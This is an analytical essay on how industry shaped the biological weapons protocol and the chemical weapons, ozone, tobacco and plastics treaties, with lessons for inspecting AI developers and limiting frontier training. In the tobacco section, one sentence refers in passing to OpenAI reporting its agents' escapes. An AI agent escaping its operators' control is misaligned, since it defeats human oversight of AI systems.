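The chairman of the talks, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, presented a compromise text on 30 March 2001. It contained many of the protections that industry and the US government had asked for. But the new Bush administration had begun reviewing American policy in February. On 25 July, Donald Mahley, the ambassador who led the review, announced in Geneva that the United States could not support the text "even with changes".

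USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) gives Mahley's reasons. He said that the United States alone had thousands, if not tens of thousands, of facilities relevant to the convention. A protocol could cover only some of them, and inspectors could visit only some of those. He also argued that visits would endanger business secrets, since even a plant's capacity could reveal the size of a company's market. Competitors could also damage an innocent company by making an accusation. Mahley was equally worried about exposing American research into defences against biological weapons, a concern that the drug industry had not put at the centre of its case.

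His argument about numbers is strong. In 1998 Sweden had proposed 50 random visits a year, ten for each regional group of countries. If the United States had 5,000 relevant plants and received all ten of its group's visits, each plant would be visited on average once every 500 years. Supporters of the protocol could answer that visits would concentrate on far fewer plants, which were declared and higher-risk, and that a cheat would also have to consider challenge inspections.

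People who followed the talks closely disagree about what was lost when the United States rejected the protocol. Shortly before the US announcement, an article published by the Arms Control Association said that rejection would be "a stunning mistake". Pearson, Dando and Sims considered the protocol close to completion. They report in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* that more than 50 of about 55 negotiating states had just endorsed the chairman's text as the basis for a final decision.

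Ward (2004), who was deputy head of the American delegation until February 2001, thinks the protocol would have failed anyway. In *The BWC Protocol*, he argues that Russia wanted definitions that would shelter its own illicit work, and that a group including China, Iran, India and Pakistan wanted to dismantle Western export controls. In May 2001 those four and five other countries repeated their demand for new export rules in the protocol. Ward scarcely mentions the drug industry.

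If Pearson and colleagues' count is right, at least some of those nine must have been among the July supporters. They may have softened their positions, or accepted the text as a starting point while planning to demand more. The talks worked by consensus, so even three or four holdouts could have prevented agreement. Both accounts are obviously slanted, since Ward was defending a delegation he had helped lead, and Pearson and colleagues wanted the protocol. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Modest Progress* takes a middle position, describing the hard-line developing countries as no keener on a protocol than the United States appeared to be.

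### Other explanations for the two results

Governments consulted industry early on the chemical treaty but not on the protocol. The two cases also differ in several other ways, so early consultation alone may not explain why the treaty succeeded and the protocol failed.

The end of the Cold War clearly helped the chemical treaty. The talks were still stuck after its industry advisers had been at work for about a decade. In September 1989, the month of the Canberra conference, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to exchange data on their chemical weapons and test ways of verifying it, so the timing cannot show whether the conference or the agreement mattered more. But the end of the Cold War does not explain why the biological weapons protocol failed. Wilson writes in *Strengthening the BWC* that the end of the Cold War and the conclusion of the chemical treaty revived interest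 in verifying the biological treaty too.

The change of US administration explains more. The United States blocked formal negotiations on biological verification in 1991 under George H. W. Bush, allowed them under Clinton and ended them under George W. Bush. If the younger Bush had lost the 2000 election, the talks would probably have continued past July 2001. But the Clinton administration had also doubted that anyone could verify the convention, and Mahley had led the American delegation before the review began. The chemical treaty survived several changes of president and party.

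Biological production is also much harder to inspect than chemical production. A militarily useful stock of mustard gas runs to many tonnes and requires a large plant. Tucker writes that a few kilograms of dried anthrax could be enough, and that a 50-litre fermenter could produce them in weeks. The same equipment is used to make vaccines, yoghurt and beer. Consulting PhRMA would not have changed this, although Dando and Whitby (2024) still expect any future regime to need declarations, visits and inspections like those for chemicals.

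The drug companies also had more to lose, because they depended on secrets that inspectors could copy. And they had no damaged reputation to repair by supporting the protocol. Yet PhRMA had backed inspections under the chemical treaty, so its members were evidently willing to accept inspectors where they thought the risk to their secrets was tolerable. This suggests that the design of the inspections mattered to them.

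Early consultation with industry therefore seems a weaker cause of success than it first appears. Governments may also find it easier to bring in an industry that already has reasons to cooperate. The chemical companies probably made inspections more workable and helped to win a close vote in the Senate. The evidence does not show that they shortened the negotiations, and the biological weapons protocol might well have failed even with PhRMA's full support. Leaving PhRMA out of the drafting did not remove its influence. It lobbied a divided US government, and some of its main objections reappeared in the American speech that ended the talks.

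### Inspecting AI developers and data centres

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a system for AI modelled on the one for chemical weapons. Chips would report on their own use, cloud companies would keep logs tied to verified customers, and inspectors would audit major data centres. States could also request challenge inspections of sites they suspected of exceeding a compute limit.

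The comparison with chemical plants is reasonable for the largest training runs. Mahley thought the chemical system worked because economics concentrates production in a limited number of plants with recognisable equipment. Frontier training is similar because it needs huge data centres with conspicuous power supplies. The comparison is weaker if the rules also cover small clusters. The draft treaty on superintelligence would regulate clusters of little more than 16 advanced chips, which a company could keep in one room. Finding those would be more like looking for a fermenter than for a chemical plant.

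An AI developer's secrets resemble a drug company's more than a commodity chemical maker's. A finished model is a file that someone could copy, and its training code may reveal years of research. Developers will therefore also want managed access, which could let them show inspectors power records and chip logs while keeping the model's contents hidden. But if developers also made the final decision on what was secret, as PhRMA wanted, a company could hide an illegal training run by calling it confidential.

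International inspectors can protect secrets over long periods. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) quotes the International Atomic Energy Agency as saying it knew of no substantiated leak of the information it had collected from nuclear sites since 1970. The agency was describing its own record, and nuclear inspections do not usually expose anything as easy to sell as a frontier model. Still, this is better evidence than the drug industry had when it predicted widespread espionage.

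The same paper shows the value of consulting those who host inspections. American military services complained about the cost and disruption of earlier nuclear inspections, and negotiators simplified the procedures in the New START treaty partly in response. AI companies could similarly advise negotiators on which checks would interrupt a training run.

Inspectors will also need to read a company's records. In Iraq in the 1990s, UN inspectors who audited plant records found that the Iraqis could not account for 17 tons of imported material for growing bacteria. Tucker calls this strong circumstantial evidence that Iraq had produced biological weapons on a large scale. Inspectors could similarly use purchase records to compare the number of advanced chips a company had bought with the number it declared.

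Trial inspections are the easiest part of the chemical experience to repeat because they do not require a treaty. The drug industry also planned some, but only after the talks on biological weapons had ended in 2001. In 2004 CSIS, a Washington think tank, brought together more than a dozen senior industry scientists and managers to design them in detail.

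## The ozone and tobacco treaties: industry included and industry kept out

The chemical weapons treaty cost chemical companies few sales, but the ozone and tobacco treaties targeted products that companies sold in huge quantities. No company was a party to either treaty. In the ozone talks, governments worked with the leading producer and later put industry experts on a technical panel. In the tobacco talks, they treated the industry as an opponent.

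### DuPont's reversal on CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap chemicals of low toxicity that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and electronics. In 1974 two chemists proposed that chlorine from CFCs was destroying the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. The American company DuPont, which had nearly a quarter of the world's capacity to make CFCs, pledged to stop production if "credible research" showed a significant threat to health or the environment. It also warned that the industries concerned employed more than 200,000 Americans.

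*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes DuPont's early defeat over CFCs. In 1975 the consumer goods company Johnson Wax dropped CFCs from its sprays, and other companies followed. The US government then banned most CFC use in aerosols, while European producers kept selling CFCs for them. American manufacturers lost an estimated 20% of the world market.

When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed wider limits in 1980, DuPont helped organise producers and users into the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which lobbied against them. Pressure for limits soon faded because new studies predicted much less ozone loss and the Reagan administration disliked regulation. DuPont stopped funding its search for substitutes, on which it had spent about $70 million.

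British scientists discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. The next year two DuPont scientists modelled the effect of growing CFC production and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. In September 1986 the Alliance came out in favour of international limits, and DuPont followed. In its position statement, DuPont said it still saw no immediate hazard, but it called limiting worldwide emissions prudent and supported a United Nations protocol. It estimated that substitutes could be on sale in volume within about five years, given an incentive.

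DuPont wanted a limit on CFC growth, but in the Montreal Protocol of September 1987 governments required industrial countries to halve production by about the end of the century. DuPont supported the treaty, but its spokeswoman saw no need for the cutbacks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*. In early March 1988 the company's chairman refused a request from three US senators to stop making CFCs. A hostile case study, *Du Pont*, quotes the company's view that the evidence did not justify "dramatic CFC emission reductions".

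Three weeks after that refusal, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs as substitutes became available, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. During those three weeks, the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, had reported ozone losses of 1.7 to 3% over the Northern Hemisphere. The Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat* noted that DuPont gave no timetable.

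DuPont can fairly say that it kept its 1970s pledge, since it acted within days of the panel's report. But the company decided for itself what counted as credible research, and took about 13 years to be satisfied. The AI companies that signed the Seoul commitments also judge for themselves whether a risk is intolerable.

### Why DuPont changed its position

Maxwell and Briscoe stress profit. The two most common CFCs earned little by the 1980s, because too many factories were making them. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times as much and to face less competition, because they were harder to make. But customers would not buy them while CFCs were on sale, so only governments could create the market.

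If substitutes replaced 40% of the old volume, DuPont's sales revenue would double at five times the old price. It would fall by a fifth at twice the old price, the low end of the range its spokeswoman gave in 1987. The substitutes also cost more to make, so higher profits were likely but not certain.

But profit alone does not explain the timing. DuPont had published its findings on substitutes in 1980 and then shelved them. CFCs also brought in only 2% of its revenue in 1987, according to *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005). Falkner thinks the producers saw the treaty as a second-best outcome after a decade of fighting regulation.

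Fear of American law explains the timing better. By 1986, DuPont's environmental manager for CFCs and the head of the Alliance both believed that strict domestic rules were inevitable unless industry acted first. EPA officials said that only an immediate cut of 85% would stop chlorine building up in the atmosphere. They wanted a complete phase-out within ten years, while DuPont preferred 20 to 30. A treaty that halved production was therefore milder than what DuPont expected at home. In terms of two-level bargaining, the prospect of a worse outcome without a deal made the company willing to accept more.

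DuPont also had a reason to want a treaty instead of an American statute. After the US aerosol ban, ICI in Britain and Atochem in France kept customers that American producers lost. DuPont's support depended on assurances from US officials that the protocol would not give European producers an advantage.

DuPont later told Congress that, because of the Ozone Trends Panel's scientific findings, it had "voluntarily and unilaterally committed" to the phase-out more than two years before governments agreed to one (DuPont's testimony). An executive testified that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. Maxwell and Briscoe respond that there was little left to discuss, because management had been moving towards substitutes since 1986. Falkner adds that the panel did not prescribe a policy, and that DuPont could have kept defending a 50% cut, as most CFC users did.

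Science clearly mattered to DuPont's decision in March 1988, because little else had changed since its chairman's refusal. But Atochem had access to the same research in 1987 and opposed the treaty until the end of the talks. The ozone evidence and the threat of regulation probably forced DuPont to choose, and the substitutes made its choice affordable.

DuPont's change of position in 1986 split the industry and made the protocol easier to conclude. Formal talks took only about nine months, from December 1986. But DuPont and its allies had spent much of the previous decade resisting regulation, so including the company saved time only once it wanted a deal.

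### Industry experts on the technical panel

The protocol's member governments reviewed it every few years, using reports from expert panels that the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) gave them. Industry specialists sat on the technology panel, where they were supposed to act as technical experts, not as representatives of their employers. The panel could only advise, but Falkner's account shows that the treaty followed its findings closely.

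| What the panel found | What governments then agreed |
|---|---|
| 1989: the world could cut the five controlled CFCs by more than 95% by 2000 | London, 1990: end them by 2000 |
| 1991: nearly all CFC use could end between 1995 and 1997 | Copenhagen, 1992: end most CFCs by 1996 |
| 1995: ending HCFCs by 2015 was feasible but would cost too much | Vienna, 1995: end them by 2020, with ten more years of supplies for existing equipment |

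HCFCs were a transitional substitute for CFCs that did less damage to the ozone layer. DuPont and Atochem had invested heavily in them and lobbied for late deadlines. The panel's advice suited the producers both times, since it hastened the end of CFCs and prolonged the use of HCFCs. That does not prove bias in 1995, because much of the equipment that used HCFCs would last well beyond 2015. But an expert's employer might influence this kind of judgement about cost.

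CFC users generally had different interests from the producers, and some disproved the producers' claims. Electronics manufacturers had long called the cleaning fluid CFC-113 essential, and chemical companies reported that it would be especially hard to replace. In 1988 the telephone company AT&T and a partner announced an alternative that did not come from the major chemical companies. Other manufacturers changed their processes so that circuit boards needed no cleaning. World consumption of CFC-113 fell by 54% between 1988 and 1992, from 276,700 to 126,500 tonnes.

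Governments occasionally moved more slowly than the producers. DuPont planned to stop making CFCs in 1994, but American carmakers warned that 140 million cars still needed them for air conditioning. The US government asked DuPont to continue for another year.

A technical panel for AI could copy this arrangement. Developers would know whether a proposed test was feasible, while cloud companies, customers and academic researchers could challenge developers' claims that something was impossible. Members of the ozone panel also declare their interests every year, as forms published by UNEP show, and an AI panel would need the same safeguard.

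### Why tobacco negotiators treated the industry as an adversary

Lawsuits in the United States made millions of internal tobacco company documents public in the 1990s. A committee of experts studied them for the World Health Organization (WHO) and found that the industry had long and deliberately tried to undermine the work of governments and WHO against smoking. WHO's member states cited this finding in 2001.

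The companies also tried to prevent the new treaty. *Project Cerberus* (Mamudu, Hammond and Glantz, 2008) describes how British American Tobacco, Philip Morris and Japan Tobacco developed a voluntary global code between 1999 and 2001 as an alternative. The companies had planned for an independent body to audit the code, but the version they published in September 2001 had none. Governments went ahead with the treaty.

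Article 5.3 of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control (2003) requires governments to protect their health policies from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". According to WHO, the members adopted the *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3* in November 2008. The guidelines start from a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the industry's interests and public health, because its product is addictive and lethal.

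Under the guidelines, governments should meet tobacco companies only when regulation strictly requires it, and in public if possible. They should refuse partnerships, voluntary codes and help with drafting laws, and should keep company employees off their delegations to treaty meetings. They should still require companies to report on production, revenue and lobbying. The guidelines advise governments on how to meet their duty under Article 5.3, and governments need to follow them only as far as their own law allows.

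Similar guidelines for AI would have ruled out much of what governments did between 2024 and 2026. They could not have accepted the Seoul commitments or the White House accord that Mark Zuckerberg first drafted. Legislators would have had to decline Dario Amodei's help in writing a bill. But governments could still have ordered OpenAI to report its agents' escapes.

### How long the tobacco treaty took

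Countries first called for a tobacco treaty in 1995, but talks did not begin until 1999. The tobacco dates below come from *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues, 2019).

| Stage | Ozone protocol | Tobacco convention |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | December 1986 to September 1987, about 9 months | 1999 to May 2003, about 4 years |
| Ratification | September 1987 to January 1989, about 15 months | May 2003 to 27 February 2005, about 21 months |
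| Implementation | From January 1989; most CFC production in industrial countries ended by 1996 | From 27 February 2005; still under way |

The ozone protocol was negotiated faster than the tobacco treaty, but it covered a few chemicals made by a small number of producers, and it built on a general convention that governments had signed in 1985. The tobacco treaty covers advertising, taxes, packaging, smuggling and smoke-free places. The difference in negotiating time is therefore weak evidence of the effect of keeping companies out.

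Excluding the industry did not deter countries from joining the tobacco treaty, which had 183 parties by March 2026, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Overview of Key WHO FCTC Articles and their Guidelines for Implementation* (2026). The United States is not a party. It signed in 2004, but no president has sent the treaty to the Senate. A tobacco treaty can still do a lot of good without the United States, because smoking in France harms people in France whatever Americans do. An AI restraint agreement without the United States would leave most of the leading AI companies unrestrained.

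### What happened to smoking

Researchers disagree about whether the treaty reduced smoking. Hoffman and colleagues studied cigarette sales in 71 countries, which account for more than 95% of world consumption. Consumption per adult had been falling since about 1985, and they found no sign that it fell faster after 2003. Adults in high-income countries each smoked over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than the study's model predicted, while those in low- and middle-income countries each smoked over 500 more.

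In *Reductions in smoking due to ratification of the Framework Convention*, Paraje, Flores Muñoz and colleagues (2024) counted smokers instead of cigarettes in 170 countries, excluding China, and compared the ten years after each country ratified with earlier trends. They estimated that ratification led to 24 million fewer smokers under 25, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 47.6 million. Relative to earlier trends, the share of young people who smoked fell about three times as fast in countries that raised tobacco taxes substantially.

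The two studies can both be right, because a treaty might stop some teenagers from starting to smoke without yet changing total sales much. Hoffman and colleagues got the same global result when they removed China from one of their two analyses, so China's absence from the second study does not explain the disagreement. The findings by income also conflict. Paraje and colleagues found that the decline in youth smoking slowed in high-income countries after ratification, while Hoffman and colleagues found the largest fall in consumption in those countries.

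Neither study tests Article 5.3 separately, so neither can show whether keeping the industry out helped. Both suggest that strong national measures matter more than ratification, and companies can fight those measures in each legislature even if they have no access to the treaty talks.

China's experience is a warning about the limits of excluding industry. The share of its under-25s who smoke rose from 10.7% in the year it ratified the tobacco treaty to 13.1% ten years later. Paraje and colleagues note that state-owned companies supply most of the Chinese market and have an interest in keeping consumption up. Under the guidelines, governments should keep state-owned companies off their delegations too, but the finance ministry that depends on the revenue still has a say. A ban on company delegates would likewise do little to make a government independent of an AI developer it sees as a national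 asset.

### The plastics talks

Governments began negotiating a treaty on plastic pollution in 2022 and meant to finish within two years. Industry representatives can attend as observers. The Center for International Environmental Law (2025), a campaign group, counted 234 lobbyists for fossil fuel and chemical companies at the Geneva session in August 2025, up from 221 at the previous one. *Plastic treaty talks overrun by fossil fuel lobbyists, campaigners say*, in The Independent, gives the industry's own figure of 136 delegates, against more than 1,500 people from non-governmental organisations. Industry therefore made up between 5 and 9% of the roughly 2,600 people who attended.

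The Geneva session ended without a treaty. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 5–15 August 2025* (2025) identifies two main disputes, over whether the treaty could cover plastic production and over who would pay. Delegates had never agreed on a rule for voting when consensus failed, so a few governments could hold up the text.

Those governments were mainly producers of oil and plastic. About 100 countries want the treaty to address production growth, while the United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers oppose any limit, according to KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits*. The American industry association also warns against production caps, a position close to the US government's. The published record does not show how far one influenced the other.

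States formally blocked the text, and they probably would have done so without any lobbyists in Geneva. Saudi Arabia sells oil and owns much of its petrochemical industry, so it has little need for companies to explain its interests. Companies may have had more influence in Washington, and a rule like Article 5.3 would have to apply there to be useful.

The plastics treaty talks are due to resume in Nairobi in March 2027. Their new chair, Julio Cordano, thinks a deal is possible there, according to CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026). He has written a paper with draft options, one of which would exclude production limits from the treaty. Environmental groups say the paper favours the plastics industry, and the industry's American association calls it a positive step. If governments choose that option, they may get a treaty, but without the part that would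 cost producers the most.

### Whether companies can prosper under the rule

The companies' behaviour depended largely on whether they could prosper under the rule. DuPont could replace a cheap product with a more expensive one. The chemical companies that backed the weapons treaty kept nearly all their customers, and would have lost exports if the United States had stayed out. Cigarette makers in 2003 had nothing comparable to sell to people who stopped smoking. Plastics producers can tolerate better waste collection, but a production cap would directly limit their sales.

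A company judges each rule against what it expects to happen without it, so it can support one rule and fight another, and its position can change. DuPont opposed limits on CFCs until it expected the EPA to impose worse ones. Rivals can also disagree about the same rule. Philip Morris backed the 2009 law that put American cigarettes under federal regulation, while smaller competitors complained that the law's limits on advertising would protect Philip Morris's lead.

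A company can prosper without getting everything it wants. Congress taxed the windfall that DuPont would have earned as CFCs became scarce, and limited HCFCs despite the company's opposition. DuPont continued the phase-out anyway because it had already committed itself to the new products.

### Which rules AI companies could live with

Rules on testing and incident reports resemble the ozone case. The largest developers already run many of the tests, can spread the cost over large sales, and may gain customers if an accepted test makes their models easier to trust. OpenAI and Anthropic asked for such rules in 2026. Smaller developers have more reason to object, as did small CFC producers that could not make the substitutes.

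A limit on training is harder to classify. It has some advantages for a frontier company, which would spend less on training and whose engineers could build products on existing models. Customers have probably not yet found all the uses of the models they have. A company could also charge more for a model that no rival was allowed to surpass. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have large businesses outside AI, as DuPont did outside CFCs, and could survive a long halt more easily than OpenAI or Anthropic.

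The main counterargument is that frontier companies have no obvious substitute to sell. The phase-out removed CFCs from the market, so customers had to buy something else. A limit on new models would leave the old ones in use, including open models that people have downloaded and can run without paying the developer. Investors have also valued frontier companies for the models they expect these companies to build. A company whose share price depends on that expectation could lose far more in market value than it saved on training.

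The design of the limit makes a large difference. Under a fixed cap, rivals could keep training until they caught up with the leader, and competition would push prices down. If every company had to wait equally long between models, the leader would keep its lead. Suppose the company in the earlier example, with annual sales of $40 billion, experienced the following effects.

| Rule | Saved on training each year | Lost sales each year | Net effect |
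|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap that rivals can reach | $15 billion | $20 billion | Loses $5 billion |
| Equal delay for every company | $5 billion | $2 billion | Gains $3 billion |

The figures are invented, but they show why a leading company might sincerely support a slowdown but fight a cap. They also suggest that companies behind the leader would oppose a delay because they would lose their chance to catch up.

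The draft treaty on superintelligence, which would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP for perhaps decades, is closer to the tobacco case for companies that do little except build frontier models. But the comparison is incomplete. WHO could call the conflict irreconcilable because cigarettes harm people when used as intended, whereas most uses of AI are legal and many are helpful. The people who run frontier companies would also be no more likely than their customers to survive a catastrophe. And AI companies have asked governments to impose some restraint, which cigarette makers mostly did not.

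Governments can change companies' incentives. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside it, so a producer could not avoid the treaty's limits by moving to one of those countries and exporting back to members. An AI agreement could reserve its members' markets for developers that comply, which would matter most to companies that sell worldwide.

The threat of a stricter law may matter even more. DuPont began to support international limits when it thought the EPA would otherwise impose harsher ones. American AI companies had little reason to fear stricter laws in late 2026, because the US president had rejected a slowdown. Companies that opposed restraint could therefore expect to do well without an agreement, while any company that wanted restraint could not count on a law to hold back its rivals.
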